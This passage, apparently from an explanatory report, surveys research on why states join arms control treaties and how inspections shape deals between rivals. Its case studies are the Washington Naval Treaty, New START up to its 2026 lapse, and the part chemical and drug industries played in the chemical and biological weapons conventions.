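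The evidence that security needs affect joining is stronger than the evidence that pressure from neighbours does. A government that depends on nuclear weapons is very unlikely to ban them, whatever its neighbours do. But neighbours may sign the same treaty because they face the same lack of threats, and counting their signatures cannot separate that from pressure. Wallace found a regional effect for Protocol I, while Simmons and Danner found none for the Court. The study of the nuclear ban does not measure war. It counts a state as having a security reason to stay out only if the state relies on nuclear weapons, so a country under attack that does not rely on them is counted as having no such reason.

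### Political upheaval and deals between enemies

All these studies examine when a country joins a treaty that others have already written. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) examines when potential enemies strike a new deal with each other. She catalogued about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, so they are only somewhat more common than wars between states. She argues that political upheaval in one country makes an agreement more likely, even if nobody knows whether the new leaders are better than the old ones.

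Vaynman's 2014 dissertation, which has the same main title, tested this on agreements between 1816 and 2007. She found that leadership changes and public unrest each made an agreement more likely, after controlling for other influences on arms control.

Vaynman argues that upheaval in a state changes what its rival believes. A government that is sure its enemy will cheat won't sign an agreement. Upheaval on the other side makes it less sure, so a deal becomes worth trying if inspections are strict enough to catch cheating early. Vaynman calls this path "risking". Upheaval has a milder effect between states that already trust each other. They may have relied on an informal understanding, and now write it down with some light reporting as a hedge.

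The payoffs from the race dilemma show how risking can work. Side A gets 2 from a mutual race, 3 from mutual restraint, and 1 if it restrains itself while B cheats. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that inspections cost A 0.2 and that early warning raises its payoff against a cheat from 1 to 1.8. If A puts the chance that B will comply at 10 per cent, an inspected agreement is worth

0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 1.6 = 1.72,

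which is worse than racing. If a change of leadership in B raises that chance to 50 per cent, the agreement is worth 2.2 and A should sign. Without inspections it would be worth exactly 2, no better than the race.

Vaynman's main illustration is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. That September, Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Moscow, Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to interpret Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran-Contra scandal and the Republican losses in the 1986 elections. The two sides signed the treaty in December.

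This can be reconciled with the point that a bargain is harder to keep when a change of regime may end it. Doubt about the future weakens existing cooperation, but it can make cooperation possible where a government had expected only hostility.

Cases that follow a defeat are difficult to interpret. Vaynman's list includes agreements that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Germany's new government accepted limits on its army in 1919 because Germany had lost the war, which had also brought down the Kaiser. Controlling for other influences reduces this problem only to the extent that the data record them.

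### A rough count of wartime joiners

None of these studies counts how many states joined an arms control treaty while they were at war. A rough tally from joining dates shows that at least ten countries ratified or acceded to the mine ban during a war on their own territory: Uganda in 1999, Colombia and the Philippines in 2000, Algeria in 2001, Afghanistan in 2002, Burundi and Sudan in 2003, Iraq in 2007, Somalia in 2012 and Lebanon in 2026. That is about 6 per cent of the 167 states that have ever joined, including the five that left. Counting small or dormant insurgencies as wars would add several more.

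The tally shows that governments have joined during some kinds of war. Nine of the ten were fighting rebels at home, and in the tenth, Lebanon, the fighting was mainly between Israel and Hezbollah. None joined while its own army was holding off an invasion. Ukraine, which later faced one, had ratified in peacetime. The tally cannot show whether war slows joining. That would require comparing, year by year, the rates at which countries outside the treaty joined when at war and when at peace.

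Some countries on the list also had both a war and a change of government. Afghanistan joined within a year of the Taliban's fall and Iraq four years after Saddam Hussein's, both under governments that American-led invasions had made possible.

### Whether members would have behaved the same anyway

Joining a treaty is only useful if it changes what a state does, and this is much harder to establish. States choose which treaties to join, which creates a selection problem. If they mostly join treaties that require what they already meant to do, members will have excellent compliance records even though the treaties did not cause them.

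*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains it by describing three kinds of member. Some countries never wanted a bomb and lost nothing by joining the NPT. Others wanted one but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then held them back. In a third group, new leaders inherited a treaty they regretted and stayed in it because leaving would have exposed their plans. The treaty restrains only the last two kinds, and all three have reason to claim that they belong to the first.

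Selection can also make a treaty look less effective than it is if the worst offenders join soonest and members are simply compared with non-members. Wallace found that states with worse conduct in earlier wars were more likely to join the Geneva Conventions. The estimated difference in the yearly chance of joining was 30 percentage points, with a very wide margin of error.

Simmons and Danner asked whether joining the International Criminal Court helped to end civil wars. Among the least democratic governments, those that had ratified were almost eight times as likely to see a pause in fighting of at least a year. The estimate rests on 28 countries and 16 pauses, and it was not significant when they sorted governments by the rule of law instead. A government that wants peace may also be readier to join. To allow for this, they predicted ratification from features that they thought had no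 bearing on peace, such as whether joining required a constitutional amendment and how many human rights treaties a country had signed. Joining was still linked to more peace agreements. But a government that signs many human rights treaties may well be more inclined to make peace, which would weaken the correction.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most careful statistical study of the NPT. Of the 13 earlier statistical studies they reviewed, six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated how likely each country was to have ratified the treaty in each year, then paired similar cases inside and outside the treaty and compared the outcomes. According to CSIS, non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in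 a given year, and members had a 1.14 per cent chance.

That is a gap of nearly six to one. Fuhrmann and Lupu also calculated that an unmeasured influence would have to be quite large to reverse the result. This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrains its members, but it is not conclusive. The influence most likely to distort the result is a government's private wish for a bomb, which is also the one governments work hardest to hide. Historians still disagree about when some weapons programmes began and ended, and so few countries have built a bomb that recoding a handful of cases can change a result. Nearly every country has also joined the treaty, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

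De Klerk ordered South Africa's bombs dismantled more than a year before the country joined the treaty. A data set that records only the year of joining can make this look like a success for the treaty, because South Africa had bombs only before it joined. The prospect of membership may have influenced de Klerk, but such a data set cannot show whether it did.

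## Agreements between great powers in an arms race: the Washington Naval Treaty and New START

In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty. In 2010 the United States and Russia agreed to limit their long-range nuclear forces in New START. Each treaty restrained an expensive competition for more than a decade, but Japan left the naval treaty, and New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

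Great powers in an arms race rarely sign arms control treaties, even though, as Coe and Vaynman point out, they could in principle negotiate the same balance of power that they reach by arming, and save the money. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete because a state can prove that it is honest by letting inspectors in. They model when a state can safely do that.

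### A model of monitoring

State A worries that state B will arm. The two are in a dispute over something they can divide, such as territory or influence, and whatever one gains the other loses. Each round runs as follows:

1. A either acts against B or offers B a share of what they dispute. Acting can mean war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, and it ends the game.
2. B decides whether to admit monitors, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
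3. If B accepted, it decides whether to try to arm. An attempt costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, everyone knows at once, and B can demand a larger share from then on.
4. If the attempt fails, A may still find out about it. Monitors make this more likely, but even without them A has spies and satellites.

Without a deal, B keeps the monitors out and arms, and A either tolerates it or acts. In a deal, B refrains from arming and A makes it better offers, until A catches B cheating. B does at least as well by keeping the deal if

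*d* × [*a* + (1 − *a*) × *m*] × *S* ≥ *d* × *a* × *G* − *k*

Here, as in the race dilemma, *d* is the weight B gives to the next round. *a* is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one round, and *m* is the chance that A detects a failed attempt. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which is the most A can offer as a reward. *G* is how much better off B would be newly armed than caught and punished by A, and *k* is the cost of trying to arm. The left side is what B expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

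In an invented example, the disputed goods are worth 10 in total. In a war A can expect 6 and B 3, and the fighting destroys the other 1, so *S* is 1. A newly armed B could expect 9, so *G* is 6. If *d* is 0.9 and both *a* and *k* are 0.1, the condition becomes 0.09 + 0.81*m* ≥ 0.44, and A needs at least a 43 per cent chance of catching an attempt. If spies and satellites can provide that, the two sides can make a deal without inspections.

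If they provide only 20 per cent, B must admit inspectors, who will also learn things that would help A in a war. B could get about 3.5 by expelling the inspectors and arming openly, so the deal can give A at most 6.5. If inspections raise what A can expect from a war above 6.5, A would rather attack than keep the deal, and B will refuse to admit inspectors. The table assumes that B's prospects in a war fall by as much as A's rise.

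| | Inspections reveal little | Inspections reveal much |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in A's war prospects for each 10 points of extra detection | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Least detection that deters B from cheating | 46% | 62% |
| Most detection that B can safely allow | 71% | 33% |
| Range in which a deal is possible | 46% to 71% | None |

The minimum is higher than 43 per cent in both columns because a stronger A must receive more from the deal, and B is more tempted to cheat when its share is smaller.

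If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however much that state stood to gain by arming. In practice, inspections can reveal more than that, and the problem is worst for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian goods, and for secretive states that make them at military sites. Inspectors can watch a few large uranium enrichment plants without learning much else, but to check that nobody is building warheads from the uranium, they would have to search military bases.

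### Iraq and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. He had suspended the programmes by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspections, which American officials took as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that he obstructed them to protect his life. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams, and the office that concealed his weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspections thorough enough to confirm that he had disarmed would also have shown his enemies how to reach him.

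The end of the Iraq case fits the model less well. In November 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors return and opened the presidential palaces to them. The United States invaded four months later, before they had finished. Better inspections might have reassured the United States, but it may have wanted to remove Saddam regardless of what they found.

In 1964 the United States proposed to freeze both sides' nuclear missiles and bombers at their existing numbers, with inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials privately decided that they did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories. In 1972 the two countries signed SALT I, which had no inspections and was the first treaty to limit their long-range missile forces. By then, each country could use satellites to count the other's missile silos and submarines, so the negotiators limited those instead of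 the missiles.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because satellites could miss the missiles' mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. Officials nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal plant. According to Coe and Vaynman's appendix, the Soviet factory that had made the banned SS-20 missile also made the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage. American engineers therefore put a scanner at the factory gate that measured the second stage through the closed canister and revealed little else.

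These cases are good evidence that officials weighed what inspections might give away, but weaker evidence that this decided the outcome. The Soviet Union had another reason to reject the 1964 freeze, which would have left it with far fewer missiles than the United States. By 1972 it had caught up, which explains its change of mind about as well as satellites do. Coe and Vaynman also chose their own cases, although the arms races they cover account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries.

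### Battleships by ratio

In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning battleships more powerful than any then afloat. Delegates from nine countries met in Washington that November, and on 6 February 1922 the five largest naval powers signed a treaty. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in the series Foreign Relations of the United States, contains the text.

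| | Battleships and battlecruisers (total tons) | Aircraft carriers (total tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The Washington Naval Treaty set the ratio among the three largest navies at 5:5:3. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The five powers abandoned their building programmes and promised to scrap dozens of existing or half-built ships, most of which they had to make unfit for war within six months. They also barred all shipyards in their territory, including private ones, from building warships above the limits for anyone, including foreign navies outside the treaty.

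Cost was a strong reason to accept limits. Britain was in debt from the First World War, and the US Congress did not want to pay for the fleet the navy had planned. In Japan, moderates feared that an arms race would burden the economy, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, also saw that a limit would shrink the American fleet, which Japan could not match. Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams, so the American delegation knew Japan would settle for 60. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases or fortifications in most of their Pacific islands, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. This made it much harder for either to fight Japan near its home waters.

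The Washington Naval Treaty included no inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. Only inspectors could have checked limits on land and air forces, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly turn to war. Britain feared that inspectors would expose how far its stocks of war material had run down. The great powers discussed land and air limits for years and agreed on none.

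The naval race moved to smaller ships. The treaty capped them at 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and the large navies began building cruisers of that size. A conference in Geneva failed to stop this in 1927. In London in 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The five powers also agreed to put off laying down replacement battleships until after 1936, as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records.

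### Japan leaves

The London treaty divided Japan. The naval staff opposed it, and in November 1930 an ultranationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who had pushed it through. Hamaguchi died the next year. In September 1931 the army began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and civilian governments lost control of foreign policy.

On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. The treaty required two years' notice and could end no earlier than 31 December 1936, so Japan met the deadline by two days. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito Hiroshi, the ambassador in Washington, explained that his government wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan would no longer accept a smaller navy than its rivals. The United States held that equal security did not require equal fleets, since it had two oceans to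 defend. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Hull (1934) expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

The long notice period gave other governments time to prepare. Congress had already voted in March 1934 to build the navy up to treaty strength, which it had never reached in carriers and smaller ships. Critics of arms control can fairly point out that the treaty restrained the United States more than its limits required, because Congress used it as a reason to save money.

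The signatories had largely complied with the limits on the number of battleships but less so with the 10,000-ton limit on cruisers, which some Japanese and Italian ships exceeded. In 1937, no longer bound by the treaty, Japan secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons with 18-inch guns. The US Navy knew that Japan was building something large but badly underestimated its size. Without inspections, outsiders could count battleships but could not reliably measure them if a country was determined to hide them.

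The Washington treaty also allowed suspension during a war, whereas the mine ban keeps a fighting state bound. According to the copy in the National Library of New Zealand, a party could suspend most of its obligations for the length of a war by notifying the others, and they would all meet afterwards to consider changes. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, had no such clause, but Russia suspended it during a war anyway.

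### New START and the war in Ukraine

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it entered into force in February 2011. It allowed each side to deploy up to 1,550 strategic (long-range) warheads on no more than 700 missiles and heavy bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), and the two regularly exchanged data on their forces. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had many more.

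Inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. They stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, though Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended New START in early 2021 by five years, the only extension it allowed. In August 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia barred American inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel.

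Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases, and said it was absurd for the United States to ask to inspect the same bases. This is the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, although Russia had created the danger by invading Ukraine. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later that year stopped sharing much of its own data.

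In 2023 Russia stopped taking part in the checks that let the United States confirm its compliance, but it promised to stay within the numerical limits. The available evidence suggests that it roughly did. The last figures the two sides exchanged, for September 2022, showed 1,549 deployed warheads for Russia and 1,420 for the United States. The US State Department later judged that Russia might have gone slightly over the limit for part of 2024 but reported no large breach, though it could not be sure without inspections.

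### After February 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include inspections. Moscow says it never received a reply, according to Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by a group that campaigns for such treaties, says President Donald Trump turned the offer down. The limits lapsed, and Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called for talks that would include China.

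Trump proposed a new agreement when Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, because he thought New START was flawed. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that he has also said the United States is already negotiating nuclear cuts with Russia and China, but the Arms Control Association found no negotiations with either country.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The last of the four points in their statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The statement sets no limits and no date for talks. Eight days earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) had relayed a report that the three countries were discussing restrictions on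 artificial intelligence in nuclear arsenals, but the declaration does not mention such restrictions.

US and Russian officials disagreed about what might follow. Three days before the summit, Matthew Whitaker, the US ambassador to NATO, thought a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, saw no grounds yet for early three-way disarmament talks, the state broadcaster RT reported.

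Nuclear arsenals are changing. The United States and Russia each hold more than 5,000 warheads and China more than 600, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. The United States and Russia are no longer required to give each other figures on their arsenals. The Pentagon projected in 2025 that China would have 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to Ozimek's *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (2026). Trump has said that China could match the United States within five years, far beyond that projection. France announced in March that it would enlarge its arsenal of nearly 300 warheads and stop publishing the total, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Russia wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons.

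China says Washington and Moscow must make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits. In Shenzhen, Xi called for a world without nuclear weapons and proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. These proposals would not require China to cut its warheads. A treaty that set limits at current levels would make China formally inferior, a status Japan accepted in 1922 and rejected in 1934. Inspections would also be riskier for China than for its rivals, because a list of warhead locations is more useful to an attacker when a country has few warheads.

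### Can enemies limit their weapons?

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, David Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues that no limit on weapons can serve the United States, Russia and China, because the United States wants to preserve the existing world order and the other two want to overturn it. He therefore expects arms control talks among them to fail. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is least needed. The United States could easily sign a treaty with Britain, for example, but has no use for one. His main historical example is the 1972 treaty limiting defences against missiles. American officials expected it to reduce the Soviet Union's incentive to build more missiles, but a large Soviet build-up followed. Trachtenberg favours talking to Moscow and Beijing but not bargaining with them.

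Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that rivals can reach agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. They say states do not need to trust each other as long as each believes the other also benefits. Their main example from a tense period is the 1987 missile treaty. They also argue that cheating does not always end cooperation. The United States negotiated the 1987 treaty during an unresolved dispute over a radar the Soviet Union was building at Krasnoyarsk, which violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

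Neither article's examples settle the matter. Egel and Vaynman list agreements that rivals reached when relations were bad, but they don't count the failed attempts. Trachtenberg lists violations but doesn't estimate what each side would have built without a treaty. The 1987 treaty can be cited for both arguments, since relations had been hostile for years but were improving under Mikhail Gorbachev by the time he signed it.

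The Washington treaty counts against Trachtenberg's strongest claim. Japan and the United States were rivals in the Pacific in 1922, with battleships under construction, and their agreement still stopped the battleship race for 14 years. It lasted only as long as Japanese leaders preferred a cheaper, smaller navy to a chance of dominating the region. Once they wanted to dominate it, no ratio that the United States could accept would satisfy them. Trachtenberg is right that a treaty cannot settle such a difference. But the two countries' aims were opposed from the start, and Japan later became willing to spend more to pursue its own.

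New START is a similar case. Russia kept admitting inspectors for six years after it seized Crimea, and it agreed to extend the treaty when relations were already poor. Both facts fit Egel and Vaynman's view. The invasion of Ukraine ended inspections, which fits Trachtenberg's. His claim that Moscow has no interest in mutual restraint is harder to reconcile with Putin's 2025 offer. The offer was self-interested, because the United States has more warheads in storage that it could load onto existing missiles. That is consistent with Egel and Vaynman's view, since they expect each side to sign only if it gains.

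In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states that want exactly opposite things can still agree because arming is expensive, which also suggests that opposed aims alone do not rule out a deal. For Trachtenberg to be right, a rival must expect to win the race for an amount it is willing to spend, or inspections must reveal too much. Both conditions may hold for China. It is catching up, as the Soviet Union was in 1964, and each year without a treaty improves the terms it could demand.

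China's position outside the treaty is a bigger problem for the United States now than it was in 2010. A new treaty with Russia alone would be easier to negotiate and verify, but it would cap American forces while China's grew. Egel and Vaynman thought three-way talks were worth exploring, but warned that terms that suit two of the powers may be unacceptable to the third. The Washington conference avoided the problem of an outside power by including every major navy of the time, which was possible because Japan, the power with the most to gain from waiting, agreed to come.

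## Chemical and drug companies facing weapons inspections

The Washington Naval Treaty bound private shipyards, but no foreign inspector visited them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, lets international inspectors enter commercial plants that have never made a weapon. American chemical companies helped write the rules for inspecting their own plants and then lobbied the Senate to accept them. Between 1995 and 2001, diplomats tried to add a protocol, or supplementary treaty, to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention that would have sent inspectors into drug and biotechnology plants. American drug and biotechnology companies worked to limit the proposed visits, and in July 2001 the US government rejected the protocol.

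### How the chemical industry came to support a ban

After the First World War, American companies that had made chemical weapons lobbied the Senate against the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned their use. They succeeded, and the United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By then the outcry over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam had convinced manufacturers that military work could damage their reputations.

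In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of US chemical production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, explains why. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would cost them no sales. They also expected better terms if they took part in the talks, and they knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look bad. They still risked losing some privacy through inspections.

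In 1987 the association's board committed to working for the treaty, and executives from ten large companies began meeting regularly with US officials. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, diplomats met representatives of about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe promised to help achieve a ban, and their experts then advised the negotiators in Geneva.

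In June 1991 these associations asked for wider inspections than governments had planned. The draft treaty concentrated on plants making certain chemicals with both civilian and military uses, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The associations wanted random inspections of every plant in the world that could make chemical agents or their ingredients. Their foreign competitors would then share the burden, and a cheating government would find it harder to hide weapons production in an ordinary factory. The US government liked the idea until it realised that inspectors might reach sensitive military sites. Some developing countries wanted to shield their young chemical industries. The negotiators adopted a narrower version.

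Industry also took part in trial inspections. Fred Webber, the association's president, told senators in 1997 that companies had helped develop the rules and had put them to "live-fire tests over and over again", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration tested its draft declaration forms with companies and revised them after hearing their comments.

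### What made the inspections bearable

Companies mainly feared losing trade secrets, because inspection teams would include people from rival countries. The Office of Technology Assessment thought inspections might add only slightly to the risk of industrial espionage, since spies had many other ways to get the same information. It also thought companies could manage the risk if they prepared.

The treaty reduces the burden by sorting chemicals according to risk. Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin and mustard agent and their closest ingredients, which have almost no commercial use. Only a few drug companies, makers of toxic cancer medicines, expected to fall under it. Most companies deal with the other classes:

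| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Other organic chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Thiodiglycol, an ink solvent one step from mustard agent | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used in industry | Most carbon compounds, excluding pure hydrocarbons and explosives |
| Yearly output that can bring inspection | 10 kg to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Notice | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
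| Longest routine visit | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| US plants over the reporting threshold (1993 estimate) | 200 to 300 | About 1,000 | At least 10,000 |

No plant in these classes receives more than two routine inspections a year. A country receives at most 20 a year across the two lower-risk classes, or three plus 5 per cent of its declared plants if that is fewer. On the 1993 estimates, a US plant in those classes had about one chance in 550 of being inspected in any year. A country with only 40 such plants could receive up to five inspections, or one for every eight plants. The cap therefore lowers the chance of inspection most in countries with the largest chemical industries. One chance in 550 would do little to deter cheating, so in those countries the treaty relies more on inspections of Schedule 2 plants, on intelligence, and on challenge inspections, which one party can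 request at a site in another.

Plants can also use "managed access", which lets an inspected party lock away data and cover sensitive equipment (Vaynman and Volpe 2023, *Dual Use Deception*). In a challenge inspection, a government that limits access must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. For example, a company can hide a reactor's design and still let inspectors check what came out of it.

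Chemical companies were also used to inspectors. They spent about $4.9 billion complying with US environmental rules in 1992, according to their trade association. At one company with 50,000 employees, about 1,700 people spent most of their time supplying data to regulators. The treaty added foreign inspectors and tighter deadlines to what large companies already did, though small ones had fewer staff to handle the work.

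The treaty also limits trade with countries that stay out. Parties may sell Schedule 1 chemicals only to one another, and three years after the treaty took effect they had to stop selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties. They can sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-party only if it certifies that the use is peaceful. The CBW Conventions Bulletin (2007) describes the restrictions as mainly a way to penalise non-parties and give them an economic reason to join.

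### The Senate fight of 1997

Because the Chemical Weapons Convention binds companies only through national law, the United States needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty and a simple majority in both houses to pass a law carrying it out. That law had to punish violators, protect company secrets and let inspectors in without breaching the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that companies might go to court to keep inspectors out. Many small firms did not know that the treaty would affect them. When the government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on it in 1993, only 110 took part.

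Republican opponents in the Senate, led by Jesse Helms, argued that the most dangerous states would not join, that cheats would escape detection and that foreigners would search American businesses. Supporters cancelled a vote in September 1996 when they seemed likely to lose. Business opinion was divided too. *Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the witnesses at a Senate hearing in April 1997, who included both Webber and the head of the United States Business and Industrial Council, which opposed the treaty.

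But the large trade associations supported the treaty. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a campaign document from the Federation of American Scientists, lists the chemical manufacturers and the main associations of drug and biotechnology companies. According to a news report kept by the federation, one chemical executive remarked in March 1997 that senators kept acting surprised that the industry supported the treaty.

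By then the trade limits threatened American companies, because the treaty was about to take effect whether or not the United States joined. In a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*, Webber warned that the industry could lose "hundreds of millions in overseas sales". That was roughly 1 per cent of its $60 billion in exports. The companies had already supported the ban for almost twenty years, so the threatened sales were more a useful argument to put to senators than the reason for the industry's position.

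The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, five days before it entered into force. It would have failed with eight fewer votes in favour, so determined opposition from the chemical industry might well have defeated it. Goldman, a US official, said in 2002 that the treaty would never have entered into force without the industry's support. That is hard to prove, because the treaty needed 65 ratifications and had them before the Senate voted, although companies in other countries had also backed it.

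In October 1998, a year and a half after the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed the law that bound American companies to it. The law allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Other governments could claim the same exceptions, which would make cheating harder to prove. The Syrian government committed the worst known breaches of the treaty. The chemical industry has kept supporting it, and ICCA (2023), the international council of chemical trade associations, assured the treaty's parties that this support would continue.

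### What inspectors would have done in drug plants

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of germ weapons but has no inspectors. Negotiators left them out partly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted them. The United States had already abandoned its own germ weapons, in which it saw little military value, and assumed that Moscow had little reason to cheat. But the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme.

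In 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to make compliance easier to judge. In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a 218-page compromise. *Allergic Reaction* (Rosenberg 2001), an article urging the United States to accept it, describes the plan. Governments would declare the sites most useful to a weapons programme. Inspectors would visit some of these at random and could visit others to clear up questions about a declaration. A government that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation. Inspectors could not take samples on ordinary visits, and the host government would control what they saw.

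Rosenberg did not expect such visits to uncover weapons. She argued that if inspectors might come, a government would avoid using a commercial plant as cover and would instead have to build a secret site, which intelligence services might find.

American drug companies objected that weapons inspections could expose their secrets, damage their reputations and raise their costs. The BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* quotes a 1998 paper in which their trade association, PhRMA, made all three points and warned that medicines would become more expensive. The companies worried most about living material, because a few stolen bacteria will multiply by themselves, while a thief who takes a sample of a chemical still has to work out how to make it cheaply. Woollett's *Biological Weapons Convention*, which a PhRMA official wrote with members of the Federation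 of American Scientists, quotes a 1999 US law on this point. Congress found that a single strain of bacteria could represent a large share of a company's investment, and that losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

An earlier visit had also made the industry more suspicious of foreign inspectors. In 1994 the State Department arranged for Russian officials to visit a Pfizer plant in Indiana under an agreement with Russia and Britain on germ weapons, but it handled the visit poorly.

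These companies did not reject all inspections. Their associations had supported the chemical treaty in 1997, although it covered many of their plants because manufacturers make most medicines by chemical processes.

### The American rejection

More than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part had spoken in favour of Tóth's text by 25 July 2001, when the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. In *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) he gave several reasons:

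- The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing, so no declaration could be complete.
- Inspectors would visit a random sample of an almost random selection of sites, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.
- Visits could expose company secrets and American research on defences against germ weapons.
- Some governments wanted to use the protocol to dismantle export controls.

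He said the United States could not support the text even with changes. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) reports that few governments had expected the United States to reject the whole negotiation as well as the draft.

The visits could not verify compliance, as Mahley said, but the protocol's supporters had never promised that they would. His own government had also helped to weaken the visits. According to Rosenberg, the United States had insisted on exemptions for biodefence sites and opposed declaring production plants other than those for vaccines. *US Jeopardises BWC Protocol* (Rissanen, 2001) adds that American officials criticised the visits as poor verification after refusing to let them have any verification role.

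### How much the companies' opposition mattered

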